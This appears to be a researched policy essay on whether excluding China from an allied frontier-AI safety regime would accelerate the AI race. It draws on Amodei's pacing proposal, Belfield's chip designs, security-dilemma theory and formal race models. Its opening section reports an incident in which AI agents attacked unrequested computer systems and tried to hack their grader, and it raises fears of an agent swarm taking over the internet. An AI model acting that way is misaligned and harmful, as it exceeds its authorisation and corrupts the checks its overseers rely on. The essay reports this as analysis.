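# Would leaving China out of an AI safety regime speed up the race it is meant to slow?

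## The proposals, and the dispute over leaving China out

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since 2023 researchers, executives and officials have argued over whether these companies should slow down so that safety research can keep up. A company or country that slows down may be overtaken by one that does not, so several plans start with a small group. The United States and its allies would agree on rules and a way to check that members follow them, and would bring in China later or not at all. Critics expect Chinese leaders to see such a regime as one more attempt to hold their country back, and to respond by speeding up. Its defenders think that only a group with a secure lead can risk slowing down.

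### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, called on his own industry in September 2026 to slow down. He gave two reasons. First, around that summer, AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

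He proposes pacing, which means advancing AI capabilities more slowly than companies could, so that they have time to make their models safe. He does not ask for a pause, the extreme form of pacing, in which training stops altogether. His plan has three steps.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders ongoing access like that of an employee. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps to assess both finished models and the process of training them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside some banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for its competitors.
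2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this raises legal problems, and he says it will need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

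China is therefore not part of the second step and joins at the third. Amodei adds that the steps need not happen strictly in order, so talks with Beijing could begin before the companies have agreed on anything.

He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He thinks that spending this time on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do reliably what their makers intend, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In his view, a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, but the models of 2026 give researchers plenty to study. He also expects a coordinated slowdown to leave the American lead intact.

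The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that the company proposing the slowdown was winning the commercial race. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, noted that China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering".

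The lead and the pacing in the plan are both less definite than they sound. People usually measure the lead as the number of months between the best American and the best Chinese models. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the United States should lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a small advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy or engineering talent. Leicht and Singer list three things that could be paced: what a model can do, how much compute a company devotes to research, and how it divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones.

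### Belfield's allied designs

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. It appeals to people who design regimes because governments can see and count it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, writes that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computation as its GPT-2, and that a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply of the most advanced chips. He bases two proposals on that concentration.

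His Secure Chips Agreement borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties restrict exports of nuclear material to states that have not satisfied international inspectors. Members would likewise refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that a new international AI agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. They would first register every such chip, then audit who holds them, then require security features on the chips themselves, and only in the fourth phase withhold chips from states outside the system. A state could not get around the restrictions by stockpiling, since each generation of chips goes out of date within years or even months. Members could reassess if the state later complied.

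On paper that offer is open to China, but Belfield expects the agency that writes the safeguards to consist of American allies. He sees a case for Chinese membership, because a forum that included every frontier state would make it harder for any one of them to undercut the others. His reasons against it are the general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to American chip controls, and the fear of Chinese espionage.

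The other proposal, a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership, would build frontier models itself. The American government, allies such as Britain, Japan and Canada, and the leading companies would jointly fund very large computing clusters, much as allied governments share the cost of the F-35 fighter. After a pilot project, the partners would scale up and eventually draw in most of the largest private training runs by giving the partnership priority access to the newest chips. Belfield calls a joint American-Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable", because the models could be strategically vital and easy to steal. China would not be a member, but in the last of five phases the partnership could share redacted risk assessments with its adversaries and perhaps admit inspectors. He argues that an allied project would alarm Beijing less than a purely American one, because a government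 would find it hard to prepare a surprise move in secret while persuading its allies and several companies to join.

Belfield accepts that Beijing could see the chip agreement as antagonistic, and that Chinese leaders could feel threatened by a partnership that prolongs their exclusion from the cutting edge. On chips, he replies that the American export controls, which began in October 2022, already cut China off, and that his agreement would give China a way to have the restrictions loosened.

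### A bloc without safety rules

The allied AI bloc that governments have formed, Pax Silica, serves a different purpose. It is a State Department initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Kertai (2026), in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, counts seven signatories at its launch in December 2025 (the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel) and 25 by August 2026. By then 35 countries had also signed a looser statement on AI opportunity.

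Neither document makes Pax Silica a safety regime. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who promotes it, told its June 2026 summit that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In the statement on AI opportunity, countries commit to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The commitments are not binding. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed another declaration, which provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

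Pax Silica still bears on the dispute because any allied safety regime would exist alongside it. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by staff of the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, treats the November declaration as bloc politics and part of an effort to hold back China's power. A Chinese official who sees a supply-chain pact that way has little reason to trust the stated aims of a safety pact with many of the same members.

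### Exclusion and denial

"Leaving China out" can describe three different situations. In one, the members don't invite China. Amodei's second step is an example, because it covers companies in democratic countries and, taken alone, places no requirements on Chinese ones.

The members may instead offer terms that China will refuse. Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If they are right, a treaty that froze today's ranking would keep China out even if it were invited to join.

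The members may instead aim the rules at China. The clearest example is a draft State Department letter that Reuters uncovered in August 2026, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Pax Silica*. In it, American officials tell 35 countries that they cannot keep to the American framework while joining a rival one led by China. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," they write. The letter does not name China, but Kazakhstan had prompted it by joining both frameworks. Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether the text would change first.

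Beijing's options depend on why it is outside the regime. It can ask to join if it has not been invited, and it can bargain if it dislikes the terms. But if the rules exist to weaken China, there is little to bargain about, and the obvious response is to work around them.

Denying a rival chips, chip-making tools, computing services or models is separate from leaving it out of a safety regime. A state can deny these things without any regime, as the United States did with its 2022 chip controls. It can also deny them to friendly countries. In June 2026, The National reported, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable access to its two newest models for every foreign national, including people in countries that belong to Pax Silica. Conversely, allied companies could agree on testing standards without China and leave Chinese companies free to buy whatever chips they like.

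| Arrangement | Why China is outside | Denial | Limits on members' own AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's second step | Not invited | None in the step itself | Yes: common standards and a limit on pace |
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Must first accept the safeguards | Yes: advanced chips | Yes: the same safeguards |
| Belfield's allied partnership | Not invited; agreements may follow | Yes: continues chip restrictions | Yes: the largest training runs move into one project |
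| Pax Silica | Members must choose sides, under the draft letter | Members encouraged to coordinate export controls | No |
| American chip controls | No regime to join | Yes: advanced chips | No |

China already faces chip controls, so a new allied regime would add exclusion to existing restrictions. Anyone who blames the regime for a Chinese reaction has to separate its effect from that of the controls.

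### What a faster race would look like

Critics say that excluding China would intensify the race, a claim that can be tested only through things outsiders can observe. One sign would be Chinese state funds and companies putting more money into chips, data centres and model development than they had planned. Companies might also release major models at shorter intervals, test them less before release, or publish less about the tests. The Chinese government might also refuse to negotiate. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in August 2026 that the American government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying them. If China walked out of that dialogue soon after an allied pact, that would be fairly clear evidence for the critics' claim.

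The other signs are harder to interpret. Chinese companies compete with one another as well as with American ones, and would spend heavily and release often under any regime. Critics claim that exclusion makes them go faster than they otherwise would, but nobody can observe how fast they would have gone without it. It helps to know whether a change came soon after the exclusion, and whether Chinese officials gave the exclusion as their reason. The race could also speed up among the allies if members cut their own testing or abandoned their limits.

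### Two chains of argument

For the critics, the damage comes about in four steps:

1. Chinese leaders read an allied regime without China as containment.
2. That reading strengthens the people in Beijing who want speed, at the expense of those who want caution or talks.
3. China accelerates.
4. The members see their lead shrinking and drop their own limits.

The result would be a faster race and no working regime. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, which is the question behind the first three steps. He agrees, though, that America cannot simply stop while China continues. Belfield, whose own designs start without China, accepts that a purely national American project might lead other states to race and take shortcuts on safety.

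In June 2026, the Toda Peace Institute responded to an earlier policy essay by Anthropic's chief executive. It argued that if the risks are as large as he describes, rules that cover only one democratic coalition leave the danger in place outside it. This objection would apply even if leaving China out provoked no one. The institute wants a United Nations process on verification, and a body with authority beyond any single coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

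The defenders begin from the same pact and reach the opposite result:

1. The allies hold together and combine their regime with denial.
2. Denial gives them a lead that China cannot quickly close.
3. The lead gives them room to slow down without being overtaken.
4. They use that room for safety work.

Anthropic has argued for the opening steps as policy. Its May 2026 paper on AI leadership described two possible versions of 2028. In one, democracies hold a commanding lead after tightening controls on compute and disrupting distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the other, looser controls or inaction leave China competitive near the frontier. The June essay combined the two policies. According to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai, it describes a trusted coalition of the United States and its allies that would coordinate on AI risks and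 tighten chip export controls. Belfield connects a lead to safety, arguing that a project well ahead of its rivals is under less pressure to race and can take the time to test its systems properly.

The defenders rely on denial to produce the lead, but the critics think it would give Beijing the best possible evidence that safety is a pretext. The two accounts could each be partly true. China might accelerate and still fall further behind because it lacks chips, or it might not react at all and the allies might use their lead to develop products faster.

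## Why a rival might answer exclusion with speed

The critics' argument depends on the claim that a government left out of a rival's pact will feel less safe and speed up. Scholars of international politics studied this reaction in cases involving navies, railways and missiles long before frontier AI existed. Their work gives reasons to expect China to accelerate, but it also identifies conditions in which China would have little reason to respond.

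### The security dilemma

No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, so each looks after its own safety, often in ways that make other states less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any fleet of that size could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever the British intended. When Germany built a powerful navy, Britain concluded that the ships could only be meant for use against Britain.

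Jervis argued that the security dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others, depending on two things. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its land than to hold one's own. When defence has the advantage, a state can offset a rival's new weapons by spending less than the rival did, which gives the rival even less to respond to, and the arms race gradually stops. When attack has the advantage, a state that waits may lose everything, so it arms early and may strike first.

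The other factor is whether outsiders can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Forts cannot be used to invade, so a state that relies on them shows its neighbours that it wants to keep what it has. The neighbours also get some warning if it later starts to buy heavy tanks and mobile guns.

The worst case is when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. Peaceful states then buy the same weapons as aggressors and have the same reasons to move first. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this. The safest case is when defence has the advantage and everyone can recognise it as defence.

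### How an allied AI regime compares

Suppose an allied regime slows its own members and also denies advanced chips to China. In AI, the equivalent of a successful attack would be a lead from which the other side could never recover. Offence therefore has the advantage if the winner's lead would be large.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, to give one state a decisive military advantage. It would have to bring a sudden leap in military capability, since other states could keep rough parity with gradual gains by building their own systems. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence. Jervis treated the threat of nuclear retaliation as equivalent to a strong defence, because nobody gains by attacking a state that can always hit back.

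Nobody knows whether AI will do either of these things, so much depends on what Chinese leaders believe. Before 1914 most European leaders thought that attack had the advantage. Trench warfare showed they were wrong, but they had already built their armies and war plans around the belief. Chinese leaders could tolerate an allied lead if they trusted their nuclear forces, but not if they expected superintelligence to disarm those forces.

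The regime would combine a slowdown with chip denial, and Beijing could more easily recognise the slowdown as defensive. A state that wanted to dominate others through AI would have no reason to slow its own development, so a slowdown that outsiders can check is good evidence of peaceful aims. Chip denial is much weaker evidence, because a government might do it out of worry about unsafe AI or to gain permanent superiority. Inspecting the models would not help much either, since frontier models will have powerful military uses and even more important civilian ones, as Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. If Chinese officials cannot observe the slowdown, they will see only the chip denial.

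Amodei expects a coordinated slowdown to leave the American lead intact. Jervis describes a dispute over a similar margin at the London naval conference of 1930, where the United States wanted to hold Japan to 60% of American strength in heavy cruisers and Japan asked for 70%. The Japanese spokesman said that the ten-point difference made an American attack possible, and that the Americans seemed to want to keep that possibility open by insisting on it. American naval officers agreed that the lower ratio would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters.

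But in 1922 Japan had accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's. In return, the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands, which made an attack on Japan harder. Salib and Goldstein argue that China would refuse a deal that kept it permanently in second place. The 1922 treaty suggests that a follower may accept second place, at least for some years, if the leader gives up the means of exploiting its lead. An AI equivalent might be a promise not to use frontier models against Chinese nuclear forces, though this would be much harder to verify than a promise not to fortify islands.

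Jervis also offers the defenders some support. He argues that fear holds coalitions together better than hope of gain does, because partners expect to quarrel over the winnings, and that a single dominant state has led most major campaigns of expansion. This fits Belfield's view that an allied project would alarm Beijing less than a purely American one, but the support is weaker for a bloc in which one member has most of the frontier companies.

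A large lead reassures only the side that has it. A state that could be cheated without serious harm has time to wait and see, which is why the defenders want a lead before anyone slows down. Jervis recalls that opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought America's margin over the Soviet Union was wide enough to let it wait. But he adds that a state that is safe because it is stronger than the others can exploit them from that position of safety. The others have little leverage over it, so they grow apprehensive and arm.

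### When pressure provokes, and when concession does

Jervis's 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, compared two accounts of how states misjudge each other. A teaching note by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera on MIT OpenCourseWare, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, also compares them.

In the spiral model, a state punishes another expecting better behaviour, but the other becomes frightened or angry and more hostile. The first concludes that the punishment was too mild and adds to it, and two countries with only minor differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, the mistake is a concession. The state that receives it thinks its threats have worked and demands more. When the conceding state finally stands firm, the other dismisses the warning and goes too far.

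Leaders find it hard to notice that they are in a spiral because they tend to believe that circumstances forced them to act harshly, and they assume the other side knows this. The other side's anger then looks like malice. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation calling the treaty a threat should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". The senator questioning him agreed, comparing the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. By that reasoning, a Soviet complaint about NATO was itself evidence of Soviet guilt. American officials who sincerely want a pact for safety's sake could easily treat Chinese complaints the same way.

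Leaders can also make the opposite error. Jervis thought British leaders in the 1930s were so alert to the danger of a spiral that they treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances.

If the spiral model fits China, exclusion combined with denial would lead Beijing to spend more, speed up releases and take less interest in talks. The allies would take this as proof of bad intent and tighten their controls, and Beijing would speed up again. Inviting China in, or loosening the controls, would ease the tension. If the deterrence model fits, Chinese leaders already want to win and are going about as fast as they can, so exclusion adds little. Firm terms would give them a reason to negotiate, while early concessions would lead them to ask for more and keep up their pace.

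Fast Chinese progress after an allied pact would therefore not decide between the two models. China's response to a concession would be more informative. If the allies eased a restriction, the spiral model would gain support if China then slowed down or agreed to inspections, and the deterrence model would gain support if China carried on as before.

The teaching note lists questions to ask before choosing between pressure and concession: whether the other state is an aggressor and sees itself as one, whether it thinks its demands are legitimate, how strong it is, and whether getting what it wants would make it stronger. For China the answers conflict. China is strong, and strong states are more likely to take a concession as a sign of weakness, which favours firmness. But Chinese leaders probably think their demand for access to a general-purpose technology is legitimate, and standing firm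 is more dangerous against a state that believes this.

Admitting China to the regime would strengthen it much less than selling it chips. Chips would add to China's capabilities, and the allies could not take them back if Beijing turned out to be hostile. A seat in the regime, or a share of its safety findings, would add much less. Someone who accepts the deterrence model could therefore favour inviting China in while opposing any sale of advanced chips.

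It also matters whether Beijing would be wrong to see a safety pact as containment. A companion note, also from MIT OpenCourseWare, uses the term "spiral model" only for conflicts that feed on misperception, not for those that grow out of real competition for security. Critics often talk as if China would misread the pact, in which case openness and patient explanation could help. But if the allies include chip denial because they want China to stay behind, Beijing would be reading the pact correctly, and explaining it better would not help.

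### A lead divided by enmity

Denial could widen the lead and exclusion could increase hostility, so each side of the dispute may be right about the direction of the effect it describes. A mathematical model is useful because it shows how the two effects combine.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, its AI has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

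A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. With an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and with 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams and that both know the gap between them. The leader chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* minus the gap, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − gap. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower's expected payoff is *s* × (1 − enmity). The follower stays behind as long as

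*s* × (1 − enmity) ≥ *s* − gap.

Subtracting *s* from both sides and rearranging gives *s* ≤ gap ÷ enmity. In the paper, the leader does best by choosing a safety level equal to the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any safer, the follower would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake.

Suppose the gap is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5. The leader can then choose a safety level as high as 0.6 without being overtaken. At 0.6, the follower would get 0.3 by staying behind (0.6 × 0.5) and 0.3 by overtaking (0.6 − 0.3), so it has no reason to overtake. At 0.7, it would get 0.35 by staying behind and 0.4 by overtaking, so the leader would lose.

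Now suppose that the allies exclude China and deny it chips.

| Case | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before exclusion | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Denial widens the gap, enmity rises a little | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Denial widens the gap, enmity rises a lot | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Exclusion without denial | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

Exclusion makes the race safer if it widens the gap by a larger proportion than it raises enmity. In the example, the gap grows by a third, so enmity can also rise by a third, to 0.67, before the leader is worse off than before exclusion. Exclusion without denial, such as Amodei's second step taken alone, can only hurt because it raises enmity without widening the gap.

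The derivation uses only the follower's enmity, because the leader wants to win however Americans feel about a Chinese victory. How bad an American victory looks to Beijing therefore limits the leader's safety, and the allies can influence that. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. A credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI with China might lower enmity without narrowing the gap.

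The model holds capability fixed, so the follower can respond only by cutting safety. It cannot spend more, build more data centres or train more engineers, the responses that critics of exclusion mainly have in mind. If extra Chinese investment brought the gap back down to 0.3 while enmity stayed at 0.8, the leader's safety would fall to about 0.38, well below its starting level.

In the paper's model, having fewer competitors usually lowers the risk of disaster. With maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the formula for teams that know one another's capabilities gives a disaster in about 92% of races between five teams and 83% of races between two. The exact percentages are artefacts of these settings, but the lower risk with fewer teams is a reason to merge projects, as Belfield's partnership would.

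More information raises the risk. With the same settings and two teams, the risk is 75% if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and 83% if both teams know both. A regime that published detailed results on its members' best models could show Beijing how much safety work it would have to skip to overtake them.

### Pausing while the follower races

In that model the follower never overtakes the leader, because the leader always adjusts its safety in time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the follower a chance of winning and the leader the option of stopping. It examines when pausing work on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built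 safely.

Four quantities describe the contest between two states. The capability gap measures how far the leader is ahead. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The harm from uncontrolled AI, *C*, is measured relative to the benefit of a safe win, so if *C* is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. The last is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, which makes the outcome of the race less predictable.

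Each state either pauses, with no risk of catastrophe from its own AI, or races, with a 15% risk if it wins. Racing raises a state's chance of beating a rival that has paused. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys. Median forecasts of the chance of human extinction from AI are around 5%, while in a survey of some 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that severe.

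Four outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds, are possible:

- Safe Harmony: both states pause.
- Preemption: both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- Trust: each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- Subversion: the leader pauses and the follower races.

The appendix gives the dividing lines. Let *q* be the probability that the rival would win if both states made the same choice. A state pauses alongside a rival that has paused if

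*C* ≥ [*W* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *q* − 1,

and it pauses even against a rival that is racing if

*C* ≥ [*sW* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *q* − 1.

*W* is the winner's advantage, and *s* is the safety level of a racing state, 0.85. *B* measures how much racing improves a state's odds and equals (1 − *s*) divided by the uncertainty. In the paper's first scenario, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (0.1), so the two conditions are roughly *C* ≥ 5.2*q* − 1 and *C* ≥ 19.7*q* − 1.

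For the follower, *q* is the leader's chance of winning, so it is large, and it grows as the gap widens. Denial therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. A follower that will probably lose anyway has little to protect by being careful. Working through the formulas for several gaps gives these ranges of *C*:

| Gap | Leader's chance if both do the same | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
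|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | none | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95% | none | none | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

Suppose chip denial widens the gap from 0.1 to 0.2. If both sides think a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good (*C* = 2), they go from both racing to only the follower racing. If *C* is 4, a mutual pause, which had depended on trust, becomes the only stable outcome. Denial helps in both cases. But if *C* is 3, denial moves the two sides from the Trust world, where they could have agreed to stop together, to Subversion, where the follower races whatever the leader does.

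Subversion begins at a gap of about 0.13, slightly less than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing, so it appears when the lead is roughly large enough to make up for what the leader gives up by not racing. This is close to what defenders of an allied bloc want, and the model supports part of their case. At a gap of 0.2, the chance of a catastrophe is about 6% if only the follower races, compared with 15% if both do. But the leader's chance of winning is also lower, at 62% rather than 88%. A bloc would have to keep accepting those odds as the follower closed in.

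Exclusion may also change the winner's advantage, which in this model partly reflects hostility between the two states. At a gap of 0.2, the follower pauses alongside the leader once *C* passes 3.6 if the winner's advantage is 1 (winner takes all), but once *C* passes 2.2 if the advantage is 0.7. With *C* at 3, the rivalry therefore ends in a mutual pause at the lower advantage and in Subversion at the higher one. If an allied pact convinced Beijing that it would lose everything by coming second, the allies' slowdown could become more dangerous.

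States are less eager to race when they are unsure whether the race has a finish line. When the two sides are level, doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers the point at which they leave the Preemption world from 1.6 to about 0.8, and the point at which both pause without needing trust from 8.9 to about 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which makes a pause more plausible. They cite open letters by AI scientists, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order, the British summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence is American or British. If China is excluded, the value of *C* that matters is the one Chinese leaders hold, but the model gives both sides the same value.

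### Whether the follower can trust a pause

Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each state does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back should therefore hold back (10 is better than 2), and a state that expects its rival to race should race (1 is better than 0).

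With those numbers, restraint is the better choice for a state that sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back. The threshold is low because mutual restraint is worth so much. If it were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would be one in two.

Katzke and Futerman justify the high value with the same premise used to argue for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner military dominance over every other country. They argue that losing control of a system that powerful would be disastrous for its owner too. Rivals would also have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, and the few people in charge of the system could overturn democracy at home.

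They also show how fear of the other side can outweigh all this. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If Washington considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as extinction, it will build its own. The same reasoning applies in Beijing. If China's leaders saw an American bloc pulling ahead and had no inspectors inside it, they would probably put the chance of an American superintelligence well above 20%.

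Verification could change that estimate, and Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about it because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. Goldstein and Salib's point about general-purpose models suggests otherwise, and it fits today's industry better, since the companies that build the strongest models also sell them to businesses and the public. Inspectors would have to check inside those companies, and a country outside the regime has no right to do that unless the regime grants it one.

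A follower that distrusts the leader has options besides speed. Katzke and Futerman expect it to steal models and research if it can, which would let it keep pace cheaply. If it cannot, it may consider attacking data centres or chip factories before the leader finishes its project. Goldstein and Salib also warn of a preventive attack by whichever side falls behind. This is a serious problem for the defenders' plan, because better security prevents theft and a longer lead prevents catching up, which leaves force as the remaining way to stop the leader.

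Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about restraint. In his model the race has already begun, and each side decides when to deploy the first artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. A catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, so each side faces the same loss whether it moves first or second. The loss therefore cancels out when a side compares the two options, and making the catastrophe worse does not slow either side down. Tan also expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings, because the prize for winning stays the same.

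The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what a pause can achieve. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses may still win, and if it does, the world is safe. Pausing therefore changes the risk, so the size of the catastrophe matters. In Tan's model, a state that waits leaves the decision to its rival and faces the same danger. Tan suggests two remedies, liability for unsafe deployment and an agreement to share the winner's gains. An allied bloc could offer China a share of the gains without making it a member or selling it chips. If Tan is right, that offer would do more to slow China than warning it about the dangers.

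### What the models assume

The models of Roussel and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman, and Tan each have two players. Armstrong and colleagues allow more, but all of their teams are equally hostile to one another. None of these models represents an allied bloc, whose governments and companies compete with one another while cooperating against an outsider. A company in the bloc might fear another member more than it fears China. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that elections and party competition can also push a government away from its country's long-term interest.

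The payoffs are assumptions too. Nobody has measured enmity on a scale from 0 to 1, or knows how many times greater the harm of a catastrophe would be than the benefit of a victory. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a single figure, 0.15, sets both the risk a racing state takes and the speed it gains. If cutting corners brought a lot of speed for a little risk, pausing would be less attractive and the ranges in the table would change. The model's states also choose only once, whereas real governments could pause for six months, see what the other side did and then change course.

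The most important omission for this dispute is that none of these models explains how exclusion changes what the excluded state believes. Enmity, the winner's advantage and the chance that a rival will hold back are all fixed inputs. In the gap-and-enmity example, exclusion succeeds if enmity rises to 0.6 but fails if it rises to 0.8. Judging which is the better guess about Beijing requires looking at what Chinese officials have said and done when American plans left them out.

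## What Beijing has said and done about American plans to slow AI

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. Within two days the Chinese foreign ministry and a leading state newspaper had condemned it. On 24 September, during a state visit to Washington, Xi Jinping stood beside Donald Trump and spoke of keeping AI under human control. Two days later the two governments announced a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The condemnation and the talks don't establish how Beijing would respond to an actual allied regime, but they show which parts of the American plans Chinese officials object to most.

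### The reaction to Amodei's essay

According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked about the essay at a regular press conference. He said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. A day earlier the editors of Global Times, a nationalist daily in the Communist Party's People's Daily group, had called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that presented containment as a concern for safety.

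*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported a harsher remark, that China's commerce ministry saw the essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". But the Associated Press story that ABC News carried the same day cites the ministry only on a different dispute. On 8 September three American agencies had formally accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The ministry replied that the charge was groundless and that the United States wanted a monopoly of the AI industry. The remark about hegemony may have been part of that dispute, so it is weak evidence of what the ministry thought about a slowdown.

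Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted twelve mentions of China in the essay and quoted three Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, called the proposals groundless and hostile. He thought Amodei contradicted himself by accepting that a worldwide slowdown needs China's cooperation while asking Washington to restrict China's chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance said that Anthropic faced growing competition from Chinese open-source models and wanted protection from it. Liu Shaoshan, director of robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen and a former colleague of Amodei, said that a company which persuades people its technology will decide the future of civilisation comes to look like "strategic infrastructure",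 which raises its valuation and its influence over policy.

Critics outside China also alleged commercial self-interest. Karpf had made a similar charge, and the newspaper quoted Western sceptics at length, including the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who thought the essay would concentrate power in Anthropic.

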